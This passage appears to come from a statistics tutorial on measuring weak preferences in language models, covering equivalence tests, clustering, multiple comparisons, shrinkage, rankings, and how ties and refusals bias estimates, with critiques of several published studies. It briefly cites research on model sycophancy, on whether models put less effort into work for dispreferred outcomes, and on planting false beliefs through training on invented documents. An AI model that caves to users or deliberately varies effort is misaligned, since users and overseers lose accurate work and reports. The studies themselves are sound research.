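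Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the average score was 0.5007, and Ferrara's equivalence test excludes effects above 0.15 percentage points. The average of that many coin tosses would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, roughly ten times what this bound implies, so nearly all the answers must have been the same with and without the alteration. The bound is valid for the answers, but it is tight mostly because the models hardly ever change them.

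### The same tests on clustered answers

All the figures for 5,200 picks in 10,000 assume independent answers to one prompt. Suppose instead that the answers come from 50 dilemmas, with 200 answers each, and that the model's choice probabilities vary between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 0.15. A claim about dilemmas of this kind in general then needs a standard error that accounts for the clustering of answers within dilemmas.

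| | Treated as independent | Clustered by dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 95% interval | 0.510 to 0.530 | 0.476 to 0.564 |
| 90% interval | 0.512 to 0.528 | 0.484 to 0.556 |
| Probability of lying within ±0.05 | nearly 100% | about 91% |
| Bayes factor, uniform prior | 37 to 1 against indifference | about 12 to 1 for |

The result, previously both significant and equivalent, is now neither. The Bayes factor now favors the other hypothesis, because the 10,000 answers carry only as much information about the average as 530 independent ones. The formula for $\text{BF}_{01}$ also assumes independent draws, so Bayesian methods don't prevent the mistake of treating the answers as independent. The researcher would need about 80 dilemmas to have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test at ±0.05 if the true average is 50%, and about 160 if it is 52%.

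A test of the average preference can miss opposite preferences that cancel out across dilemmas, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* also warns. To claim indifference in each dilemma, a researcher has to test each one separately, with enough answers for every test.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, handle clustering well in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in when a user objects. They sampled each item repeatedly and averaged its answers before comparing conditions item by item. In one experiment, they moved an instruction about the answer format from the user's objection to the original question. For Qwen3-4B's free-text answers, this changed the rate of giving in by 0.7 percentage points across 196 items. The equivalence test passed at a margin of ±4.5 points, fixed beforehand, with a p-value of 0.0415, and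 the Bayes factor favoured no effect by about 12 to 1. The p-value implies a 90% interval of about −2.9 to 4.3 points, which is only just inside the margin.

Their smaller comparisons show that the Bayes factor and the equivalence test can lead to quite different conclusions. On 28 items, naming an answer in a strongly worded objection changed the rate by 4.3 points. The Bayes factor was 3.95, which they describe as favouring no effect, but the bound for the equivalence test was ±9.0 points, so an effect of 8 points remained possible. On 39 items, a similar comparison had a bound of ±11.4 points and a Bayes factor of 2.64, which they call inconclusive. For a reader who cares about effects of 5 points, both comparisons are inconclusive.

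Chun and Elkins also checked their result with a model that clusters the answers by language model. It gave an interval from −0.054 to 0.048 in log-odds, which is only about ±1.3 percentage points near an approval rate of 50%. That is within their margin of ±3 points, so the clustered analysis supports their claim of equivalence. They describe the interval as ±5%, which would be too wide to support it. Clustering by scenario is a harder problem because they have only nine scenarios. The effect varied little among them, but Chun and Elkins acknowledge that so few scenarios could easily miss real differences.

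## Testing many options at once

The tests so far apply to a single pair of options or a single average, but studies of model values usually cover far more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, for example, ranked 15 countries, which form 105 pairs, and 50 outcomes, which form 1,225. With so many comparisons, some pairs will appear to show a preference by chance, and a researcher looking for interesting results will tend to pick those pairs.

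### False findings among 105 pairs

Suppose a model is indifferent between all 15 options, and a researcher tests each of the 105 pairs at the 5% level. On average, about five pairs will falsely show a significant preference, and the chance of at least one false finding is 99.5%. With 100 answers per pair, the most uneven pair will typically split about 64 to 36.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.05/105, or about 0.0005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never larger than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false finding is at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The correction reduces power. With 100 answers per pair, the answers have to split 68 to 32 to be significant, instead of 60 to 40, and with 20 answers they have to split 18 to 2. Detecting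 a 52% preference with 80% power takes about 11,700 answers per pair instead of 4,900.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, allows some false findings but limits their share. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values then count as findings. If the model had no preference in any pair, about $mt$ pairs would have a p-value below a given threshold $t$. If $k$ pairs fall below $t$, the share of them that are false is therefore at most about $mt/k$. The procedure picks the highest threshold that keeps $mt/k$ at or below $q$. If the tests are independent, the expected share of false findings, called the *false discovery rate*, is then at most $q$.

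The table compares the rules when the model's true probability of picking one option is 65% in 20 pairs and 50% in the other 85. Each pair has 100 answers, and $q$ is 5%.

| Rule | Split needed | Real preferences found, of 20 | False findings, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60 to 40 | about 17.5 | about 4.8 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | usually 64 or 65 to the rest | about 12 | about 0.4 |
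| Bonferroni | 68 to 32 | about 6 | about 0.03 |

Bonferroni suits a study whose main finding will be a single pair, such as one nationality against another. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for listing likely preferences to retest. With either method, $m$ has to include every test the researcher ran, so five models with 105 pairs each make 525 tests.

Equivalence tests need no correction when a researcher claims that a model is indifferent in all 105 pairs, because every test must pass and one lucky result isn't enough. A researcher who tests 105 pairs but reports only those that passed does need a correction.

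### Exaggeration in selected results

A correction reduces the number of false findings, but it doesn't make the remaining estimates accurate. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) show that a significant estimate can have the wrong sign (a *Type S error*) or the wrong magnitude (a *Type M error*). They measure Type M error by the *exaggeration ratio*, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

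With 100 answers, a result is significant only if it is at least 10 points from an even split. If the true choice probability is 51%, the true preference is only 1 point, so every significant result overstates its size by a factor of about ten or more, and about 28% of significant results favour the wrong option.

| True choice probability | Power with 100 answers | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
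|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | almost none | 1.4 times |
| 55% | 18% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| 52% | 8% | 14% | 6 times |
| 51% | 6% | 28% | 12 times |

This agrees with Gelman and Carlin's rule of thumb that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs become a problem when it is below 10%. The Bonferroni correction makes the exaggeration worse, because an estimate must now be at least 18 points from an even split to reach significance.

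Their main example is a study of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-point difference had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. But other research on sex ratios has mostly found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be eight times too large on average. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would be about 25 times too large on average.

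The calculation requires a plausible true effect from outside the study, because a significant estimate is likely to be too large. In studies of human subjects, researchers often have to guess this effect. When a model's token probabilities are available, researchers can read the choice probability of a selected pair directly and see how much the sampled estimate exaggerated it.

Some statisticians doubt that these calculations belong in an analysis. Gelman wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016) that he would not typically use them because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since Gelman and Carlin's paper recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that testing against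 a minimum effect is more coherent. For new data, a minimum-effect test with the indifference margin is the better choice. The table is still useful for judging a published list of significant pairs when the full data are missing.

### Shrinking estimates toward indifference

A *hierarchical model* tackles exaggeration by estimating all the pairs together. Let $y_i$ be the observed distance of pair $i$ from 50%, with standard error $s$, and let $\theta_i$ be the true distance. The model assumes that the true distances also follow a distribution, here a normal one centred on indifference:

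$$y_i\sim N(\theta_i,s^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The best estimate of $\theta_i$ is then

$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,y_i$$

The fraction is always below 1, so each estimate moves toward an even split, which is called *shrinkage*. The data determine how strong the shrinkage is, because the variance of the observed shares should be about $\tau^2+s^2$. With 100 answers per pair, $s$ is 5 points. If the 105 observed shares have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, $\tau$ is about 2, and a share of 64% shrinks to 52%. If they have a standard deviation of 11 points, $\tau$ is about 10, and the same share shrinks only to 61%.

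If the assumed distribution is right, the shrunken estimates are not exaggerated on average, even for pairs the researcher selected because they looked extreme. But shrinkage can remove most of a real preference if the distribution is wrong. Suppose the model is indifferent in 104 pairs and picks one option 75% of the time in the last. That one pair adds little to the overall variance, so $\tau$ is only about 2.4 percentage points, and the estimate for the pair shrinks from 75% to 55%. Its 95% interval runs from about 50.5% to 59%, well below the true 75%. This pair would easily have passed the Bonferroni threshold of a 68 to 32 split.

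The normal distribution causes this problem because it assigns almost no probability to a preference ten times larger than $\tau$. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's $t$, shrinks small estimates strongly and leaves very large ones nearly unchanged. Another solution is a mixture in which some pairs are close to indifference and others are not. A researcher who expects stronger preferences in one area, such as between humans and animals, can also give that area its own $\tau$. With 100 answers, none of these methods can distinguish a real 55% preference from noise.

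### What a shared utility scale adds

Fitting utilities also combines information across pairs. If the model is indifferent among 15 options and gives 20 answers per pair, a single pair's log-odds have a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20\times0.25}=0.45$. In a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 105 pairs, the difference between two utilities has a standard error of 0.16.

The gain comes from indirect comparisons. The answers about A and C, together with those about C and B, also provide an estimate of the difference between A and B. Its variance is the sum of two pairs' variances, so it counts half as much as a direct comparison. With 13 possible third options, the indirect evidence is worth 6.5 direct comparisons, which makes 7.5 in total. The 20 answers about A and B are therefore as informative as 150. For $k$ options and $d$ answers per pair, the standard error at indifference is

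$$\text{SE}(\hat u_A-\hat u_B)=\sqrt{\frac{8}{kd}}$$

This approach assumes that one utility scale fits all the choices. Suppose the model picks A over B 60% of the time, but A and B do equally well against the other 13 options. Direct comparisons supply only 2/15 of the evidence about the difference between A and B, so the fitted utilities imply that the model picks A over B about 51% of the time. The fit nearly erases a preference that exists only between A and B, much as shrinkage would.

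The researcher can test the fit by comparing the observed counts with those the utilities predict. With 105 pairs and 14 free utility differences, this is a chi-squared test with 91 degrees of freedom. It will detect moderate departures from the scale across many pairs, but not a single 60% pair with 20 answers. If that pair matters, the researcher should report its own count and interval next to the fitted difference. The researcher should not assume a good fit, since many of the sets of choices that Wasson and colleagues collected did not fit any single ranking.

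### The reference option

Choices reveal only differences between utilities. Adding 5 to every utility changes no choice probability, so the researcher must fix a zero point before the software can report utilities and standard errors. One way is to set one option's utility to zero. Another is to make the utilities sum to zero, as Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) do in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*.

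In the example with 15 options, the first method gives the reference option a standard error of zero and every other option one of 0.16. The second gives all 15 a standard error of 0.11. The difference between any two options has a standard error of 0.16 under both methods, so the second method's narrower intervals contain no more information. If the reference option appeared in only a few comparisons, all the other intervals would widen because each would include the reference option's error.

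For the same reason, readers can't tell whether two options differ by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap. The intervals separate only when the estimates differ by 0.44 if utilities sum to zero, or by 0.64 if there is a reference option. But for one pair chosen in advance, a difference of 0.32 is significant. A study should publish intervals for the differences, or the full covariance matrix so that others can calculate them.

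### Intervals for ranks

Many studies rank options by utility, but software will produce a ranking even when the model is indifferent. If a model is indifferent among 15 options and answers 20 times per pair, the utilities of the top and bottom options typically differ by about 0.40, which corresponds to a choice probability of 60%. That exceeds the 0.32 needed for statistical significance, but this threshold applies only to a pair chosen in advance, and the top and bottom options are chosen using the results.

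Avelar Menendez and colleagues study rankings of language models based on human votes, and the same mathematics applies to options that a model ranks. They define the rank of option $i$ as

$$r_i=1+\text{the number of options with a higher utility than } i$$

A tiny change in an option's utility can change its rank by a whole place, so the usual formulas for standard errors don't work for ranks. A confidence interval for a rank instead starts from *simultaneous* intervals for the differences in utility between options, which all contain their true values in 95% of studies. An option's best possible rank is one more than the number of options clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of options minus the number clearly below it.

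Tukey's method is a standard way of making such intervals. For 15 options, it extends them 3.39 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. With 20 answers per pair, the researcher can then rank one option above another only if their utilities differ by at least 0.55. In the indifferent example, most studies would therefore find that every option could rank anywhere from 1 to 15, which is an accurate summary. If the true probability of choosing one option over another is 55%, a study would need about 240 answers per pair, or about 25,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of separating them.

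The paper distinguishes between intervals for one option's rank and intervals for the whole ranking. Checking whether Japan is in a model's top three requires covering only the 14 differences that involve Japan, while publishing the full list requires covering all 105 pairwise differences, which makes the intervals wider. Where the data can't separate two options, the result is a partial order that leaves them unranked relative to each other.

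Avelar Menendez and colleagues also let the utilities depend on the prompt. In about 55,000 human comparisons, the estimated order of five chatbots changed with prompt length, and several became statistically indistinguishable for long prompts. A study of model values could similarly let utilities depend on the deployment context and report a separate set of possible ranks for each context.

### Resampling answers or options

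As with scenarios, the meaning of a bootstrap interval for utilities depends on whether the researcher resamples the answers or the options. In the example, resampling the answers within each pair would give a standard error of about 0.16 for a difference, as the formula does. Resampling the options, each with all its answers, treats the options as a sample from a larger set.

Resampling options makes sense for a summary such as the average strength of preference, but little sense for the utility or rank of one particular option. With 15 options, any given one is missing from about 36% of the resamples, and in the rest it is ranked against a different list of options from the original.

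Resampling answers also works badly for ranks when the options are nearly tied. Resamples are drawn from the observed answers, so an option that came first by luck tends to rank high in them too. By a rough calculation, it would finish in the top half of the 15 options in about 96% of resamples, even if it truly ranked last by a trivial margin. The bootstrap interval for its rank would then look informative even though the data can hardly rule out any rank.

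### Comparison with 1,000 randomised datasets

Another approach is to calculate the same statistic for choices made at random. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) did this for 39 models, using data from October 2024. Its survey has five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, with answers from 0 to 5. In each of 160 rounds, each model saw 100 randomly drawn combinations of answers and had to pick one.

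The combinations in a round all satisfy a linear constraint, like a shopper's budget. Moving closer to one answer means giving up something on another question, and the rate of this trade-off changes from round to round. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it picks combination A when B was available and, in another round, picks B when A was available and used less than the full budget. Economists score consistency by how far the budgets would have to shrink for all such contradictions to disappear, with 1 meaning perfectly consistent choices. The models scored between 0.17 and 0.42.

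These low scores are hard to interpret alone, because the model's favourite combination was often missing from the 100 on offer. So for each model, Seror created 1,000 datasets of random choices from the same lists. The p-value is the share of these datasets that scored at least as high as the model. This benchmark also handles position effects, such as several models picking "Option 1" in every round, because the lists were in random order and those choices therefore count as random.

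Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level. About two would pass by chance, and seven or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time if the models were independent. This is good evidence that some of these models don't choose at random, but much weaker evidence about which ones.

| Model | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gemini-1.5-flash-exp-0827 | 0.006 | 0.0013 |
| claude-3-sonnet-20240229 | 0.008 | 0.0026 |
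| gpt-4-0125-preview | 0.020 | 0.0038 |
| llama3-70b | 0.035 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen1.5-110B-Chat | 0.041 | 0.0064 |
| llama3.2-1b | 0.045 | 0.0077 |
| open-mixtral-8x22b | 0.049 | 0.0090 |

No model passes Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 5% or 10%. The two with the lowest p-values would pass at 16%. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.0013, which also rules out all seven. The smallest of 39 p-values would be 0.006 or lower by chance about 21% of the time, so 0.006 is less convincing here than it would be if only one model had been tested. Seror's claim that every provider had at least one model with consistent moral preferences depends on the individual results, so the corrected results don't support it.

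The p-values are also slightly noisy. A share near 5% based on 1,000 datasets has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a new set of random datasets could move any of the last four models across the 5% threshold. Confirming a p-value below 0.0013 would require more than 1,000 datasets, because two high-scoring ones out of 1,000 would already put the p-value above that level. With 10,000 datasets, up to 12 could score high.

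Seror then fits a utility function to the seven models that passed and finds ideal answers between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the neutral 2.5. These estimates may be weak evidence about moral views. The constraints treat high and low answers nearly symmetrically, so random choices would probably also give ideal answers near 2.5. Fitting the same function to the random datasets would show how far from neutral an estimate must be to indicate a preference.

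### The decisiveness of a fitted scale

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) uses utilities to measure whether extra training damages a model's preferences. Researchers sometimes train a model on invented documents to give it a false belief or an unusual trait. The paper compares training a finished assistant on these documents with *grafting*, which means training an earlier version of the model on them and adding the resulting change in its weights to the assistant.

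Their statistic, *μ-decisiveness*, is the average strength of preference over all pairs of items:

$$\text{decisiveness}=\text{average of }\,\big|\,2P(x\succ y)-1\,\big|$$

$P(x\succ y)$ is the probability that $x$ is preferred to $y$ under a fitted Thurstone model with equal noise for every item. The statistic is 0 if every fitted probability is one half and 1 if every preference is certain. The 500 items form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers fitted the utilities to 12,500 comparisons collected from token probabilities. The table shows the results multiplied by 100.

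| Model | Before document training | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-14B with the researchers' own assistant training | 18 | 11 | 14 |

A score of 65 means the average pair splits about 83 to 17, and a score of 33 means about 67 to 33. The first three rows show clear losses, which are smaller after grafting.

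The last row is less certain because an indifferent model would not score zero. Taking the absolute value makes errors in either direction look like preference strength, just as the random model that Mazeika and colleagues tested seemed to have preferences. Nutter and colleagues avoid sampling noise by reading token probabilities, but they present each pair in a random order and don't correct for order effects. If a model had no preferences and always picked the first option, the result of each comparison would therefore be as random as a coin toss. With about 50 comparisons per item, such a model would score about 16 by a rough calculation.

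All the scores in the last row are close to that, so the difference between 14 and 11 could come from different order effects. Asking about each pair in both orders would remove most of this problem. The paper's description of the statistic doesn't include a chance level. The researchers could estimate one by randomly swapping which item won each comparison, refitting the utilities and repeating this many times.

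To compute confidence intervals, Nutter and colleagues resample the 500 items 1,000 times and refit the utilities each time. They use the same resampled items for both models in a comparison, so any effect of the choice of items largely cancels. They caution that the intervals don't include variation between training runs and are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

This bootstrap also overstates decisiveness when preferences are weak. A comparison remains in a resample only if both of its items do, which leaves about 40% of the compared pairs, some with extra weight. The refitted utilities are therefore noisier, and noise raises decisiveness. For the model that always picks the first option, the resamples would centre on about 22 instead of 16. The bias should matter much less when comparing two models with similar scores than when estimating one model's score.

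The paper also reports how often preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The rate expected by chance is 25%, both for a model that is evenly split on every pair and for one that always picks the first option when the order is random. The rate is a useful check on strong preferences, but it can't detect weak ones. If a model prefers A to B and B to C 52% of the time, and A to C 54% of the time, the probability of a circle is still 24.9%.

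## Ties, refusals and what a report should state

The calculations so far assume that every prompt produces a usable choice between the two options. In practice, some replies are refusals, ties or text the software can't read, and some choices change when the order of the options is swapped. When a preference is weak, how a researcher handles these replies can affect the estimate more than sampling noise does.

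### Keeping only the answers that agree

Suppose a model picks option X with probability 0.55 in each order, and the two answers are independent. The researcher asks each question once in each order and keeps only the pairs of answers that agree. Both answers favour X with probability $0.55^2=0.3025$ and Y with probability $0.45^2=0.2025$, so the share of kept pairs that favour X is

$$\frac{0.3025}{0.3025+0.2025}=0.599$$

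*LLMs Contain Multitudes* drops contradictory answers as ambiguous when it compares contexts, but chance alone produces many of them near an even split. Dropping them turns a preference of 5 points into one of 10, and exactly doubles the preference in log-odds.

Filtering out contradictory pairs adds no evidence. With 400 pairs, we would expect 121 with two answers for X, 81 with two for Y and 198 with one for each. Removing those 198 pairs cuts the total from 800 answers to 404 but leaves X ahead by 80. The result is about 2.8 standard errors from an even split with or without the filter, provided that the researcher counts the kept data as 202 pairs. Counting them as 404 independent answers would give 4.0 standard errors, which is wrong because the filter keeps only pairs whose two answers match.

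A position effect makes the exaggeration worse. If a model picks X 95% of the time when X comes first and 10% when it comes second, the order-balanced average is 52.5%. The filter keeps only the 14% of pairs in which both orders give the same answer, and X wins 68% of those. A study that uses the filter should therefore also report the unfiltered average. An indifference margin of ±0.05 for ordinary choice probabilities is equivalent to about ±0.10 after filtering.

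### Bounds for missing answers

Most studies either drop refusals and unreadable replies or split them evenly between the options. Suppose a researcher sends 400 prompts and gets 176 answers for X, 144 for Y and 80 refusals or unreadable replies.

| Treatment of the 80 missing answers | Share for X |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 55% |
| Count half for each option | 54% |
| Count all for Y | 44% |
| Count all for X | 64% |

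The last two rows are *worst-case bounds*, an approach the economist Charles Manski developed around 1990. With $x$ answers for X and $m$ missing answers out of $n$ prompts, the bounds are

$$\frac{x}{n}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{x+m}{n}$$

The share for the full set would lie between these two values, whatever the missing answers would have been. The gap between them equals the proportion of answers that are missing, here 20 percentage points, and more prompts won't reduce it if the model keeps refusing at the same rate. To include sampling noise, the researcher can take the lower Wilson limit for 176 of 400 and the upper one for 256 of 400, which gives an interval of 39% to 69%. Dropping the missing answers gives a much narrower interval, 49.5% to 60.4%, because it ignores what those answers could have been.

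A weak preference can be shown only if very few answers are missing. If X wins 52% of the usable answers, the lower bound falls to 50% when 3.8% of all answers are missing. If X wins 55%, that happens when 9.1% are missing, and if X wins 80%, when 37.5% are. Missing answers also limit claims of indifference. If the usable answers split evenly, the bounds extend beyond a margin of ±0.05 around 0.5 once more than 10% of answers are missing, even before sampling noise is included.

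These bounds are pessimistic because they cover the case where every missing answer favours the same option. Researchers can safely drop failures unrelated to the choice, such as network errors, but dropping refusals can create a false preference. Suppose an indifferent model would pick X and Y 100 times each in 200 trials, but refuses in 20 of the trials where it would have picked X and 5 of those where it would have picked Y. The remaining answers split 80 to 95, so the model appears to choose Y about 54% of the time. Unreadable replies can cause the same bias if the software recognises more ways of expressing one option than the other. With reasoning models, a limit on reply length may mostly cut off close cases, where the model keeps comparing the options.

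Splitting missing answers evenly can also make a strong preference look weak. If a model picks X 70 times, picks Y 10 times and refuses 120 times, X wins 87.5% of the usable answers but only 65% after the split. A model that always refuses gets exactly 50%. A report should therefore give the number of missing answers in each order next to any estimate.

### Offering "no preference"

A researcher can avoid some refusals by adding "no preference" as a third answer. In 1960, the statisticians W. A. Glenn and H. A. David extended Thurstone's model to cover such ties. The respondent picks an option only if its utility at that moment exceeds the other's by more than a threshold $t$:

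$$P(X)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-t}{\omega}\right),\qquad P(Y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta-t}{\omega}\right)$$

The remaining probability is the probability of "no preference". The table shows results for a model that would pick X 55% of the time in a forced choice, with $\omega=1$ and four thresholds.

| Threshold | X | Y | No preference | X's share without ties | X's share with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
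| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 35.4% | 26.6% | 38.0% | 57% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 19.1% | 13.0% | 67.9% | 59% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 86.3% | 62% | 52% |

The underlying preference is the same in every row. Dropping the ties exaggerates it, and splitting them understates it, so a study should report all three shares.

Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model leads to a different conclusion. In it, X's share of the untied answers equals its forced-choice probability, so dropping ties doesn't bias the estimate of that probability. To find out which of the two descriptions fits a language model better, a researcher has to ask about the same pairs with and without a tie option.

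Forced choices and questions with a third "no preference" option are both useful because they measure different things. A forced choice shows what the model does when it must pick one outcome, which matters if a product never lets it abstain. The third option shows whether the model treats the two outcomes as equal when it is allowed to. But "no preference" could also be a trained response to sensitive subjects such as race or religion. If a model always answers "no preference" between two patients but picks one of them 60% of the time under a forced choice, the third option has hidden a preference.

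### A study in which judges called more than half of the pairs equal

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) shows how much ties can matter. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain religion. Each comparison paired a text written for an outcome in the top third of the model's ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes, and they could declare a tie.

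The design produced 8,400 pairs of texts, 75 for each combination of model, task and type of outcome. Of these, 3,865 pairs (46%) had a winner. Zhou and Ackerman excluded the ties and found that the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

The preferred outcome won about 23.6% of all pairs, the other outcome won 22.4%, and 54% were ties. Splitting the ties evenly gives the preferred outcome 50.6%, and excluding them roughly doubles its distance from 50%. Giving every tie to one outcome or the other produces worst-case bounds of 24% and 78%, which are too pessimistic here. A tie means the panel judged neither text better, so splitting ties evenly is the natural treatment. The confidence interval includes 50% whether ties are split or excluded.

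The interval comes from a bootstrap over the 112 combinations of model, task and type of outcome, which is better than resampling individual pairs. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.25 points, compared with 0.8 if the untied pairs were independent, and this gives a 90% interval of roughly 49.1% to 53.3%. Zhou and Ackerman fixed no margin in advance, but the overall result would pass an equivalence test at ±5 points and narrowly fail one at ±3. Outputs written after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of untied pairs, and even the upper limit for the utility effect is about a seventh as far from 50%. These results are good evidence that, on average, the preferred outcomes had little or no effect on quality.

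The evidence for individual tasks and models is much weaker. By the same rough calculation, only essay writing would pass at ±5 points. Grant abstracts had a win rate of 53.8% (interval 49.5% to 58.3%). They were also 4.7 words longer for the preferred outcome (uncorrected interval 1.8 to 7.5), and the judges tended to favour longer abstracts. None of the text differences was significant after the authors' correction for multiple testing, but a small effect on grant abstracts is still possible.

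Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a positive effect. The combinations averaged 138 untied pairs each, and after the correction for 28 tests, each interval extends about 13 points each way. A combination with a true win rate of 55% would pass their criterion only about 2 or 3 times in 100. Role instructions that called models "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised the average win rate to 61.2%, but only 10 of the 28 combinations passed, which confirms how demanding the criterion is.

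Ties don't arise in coding problems because each answer is either right or wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the models solved 57.7% of tasks with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

When fitting the utilities, Zhou and Ackerman counted each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option, which pulls the affected pairs towards a tie. This should matter little for the main test, because its outcomes come from opposite ends of each ranking. In a separate experiment with harmful outcomes, they removed refusals before judging, and the texts for those outcomes won 40.5% of the remaining untied pairs. A refusal is a stronger reaction than a worse text, so this figure probably understates how much the models resisted.

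### Anthropic's task-preference tests

Anthropic has used forced choices to study which tasks its models prefer, partly because preferences could matter for the models' welfare, if they have any. In the Claude 4 system card, which describes pre-release tests, Anthropic reports that it showed Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and instructed it to complete the one it preferred. The tasks varied in difficulty, impact, topic and type. Some were "opt out" tasks such as "Do nothing", and Anthropic used their average rating as the neutral point. This is a sensible way to handle some refusals, because it puts declining on the same scale as the other tasks. The description does not cover cases in which Claude did neither task.

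The ratings are Elo scores, the system used in chess, calculated over 75 rounds of comparisons. A difference of $D$ points corresponds to a choice probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

so 14 points correspond to 52% and 35 points to 55%. If each task appeared once per round, a fitted rating would have a standard error of about 40 points near an even split, too large to detect a 55% preference for a single task. Elo scores also depend on the order of the comparisons, because each result changes the ratings before the next one.

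The strong result doesn't need more precision. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% rated below the opt-out tasks, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact, and noise of 40 points could not produce such a gap. The weaker findings are harder to assess. Anthropic reports a weak preference for easier tasks and no consistent preference by topic or type, but shows the ratings as box plots without confidence intervals. A box plot shows how much ratings vary within a category, not how precisely the category's average is known. For example, if ratings had a standard deviation of 150 points within each category and each category had 100 tasks, the difference between two categories would have an interval of about ±42 points, so a 55% preference for science over the humanities could easily go undetected.

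Later tests used more tasks. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview had the highest correlation between preference and difficulty. It was also the first with a statistically significant positive correlation between preference and agency, meaning it favoured complex tasks with room for independent exploration.

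With 3,600 independent tasks, a correlation of 0.033 is significant at the 5% level, although it explains only 0.1% of the variation in preferences. If a model is the first to reach significance, that doesn't show that it differs from earlier models, because correlations of 0.034 and 0.031 are practically the same but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. It would be more useful to report each model's correlation and an interval for the difference between models, computed by bootstrapping over tasks.

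Anthropic reports in the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model, unlike previous models, shows no aversion to tasks presented coldly or contemptuously. This is a claim of indifference, so it needs an equivalence test. If the model sometimes refused tasks presented this way, the analysis has to count those refusals, because dropping them could hide an aversion.

### The same tasks with and without a forced choice

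An independent researcher followed up the Claude 4 test with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The study used the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated tasks that Anthropic had published, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Each comparison appeared in five wordings and two answer formats. In one format, the software forced the model to name an option. In the other, the model replied freely in up to 1,000 tokens, and another language model decided which option, if any, the first had chosen. Neither format offered a "no preference" answer, but the models could decline to choose in the free format.

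Each task's rating relative to "Do nothing" had the same sign in both formats and for both models. The ratings differed considerably in size, and for some tasks the intervals from the two formats did not overlap. Both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks when they could reply freely, so the intervals for those tasks were much wider. In one such reply, Haiku declined both tasks and denied having a hidden preference between bad options, but the forced format would have recorded a preference anyway.

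This shows that a forced choice can produce ratings for pairs that a model would decline to compare if allowed. It doesn't show that the refusal option caused all the differences, because the free format also let the models write some reasoning before answering. A cleaner test would keep the structured format and only add a third answer. The published summary gives intervals but not the number of answers used to compute them. The intervals come from resampling the responses, so they cover only sampling noise.

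The study also asked models to choose between sequences of two tasks, using only the forced format. For Haiku, "Do nothing" rated below many single tasks but above sequences made from the same tasks. If the ratings added up, two tasks that each rated above "Do nothing" would also rate above it as a sequence. The neutral point therefore seems to depend on how the researcher groups the options, and a task rated slightly above it may not be one the model generally prefers to opting out.

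Taken at face value, the results support a strong aversion to harmful tasks. They can't settle questions about weak preferences, because the tasks came from the two extremes of Anthropic's list. A study of near ties would need tasks from the middle.

### A model report for a weak preference

The following report describes a fictitious study. A researcher wrote 300 dilemmas in which a person must either break a promise to a friend or conceal something from an employer. For each dilemma, the model had to choose the worse option five times with the options in each order.

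| | Promise printed first | Promise printed second |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 1,500 | 1,500 |
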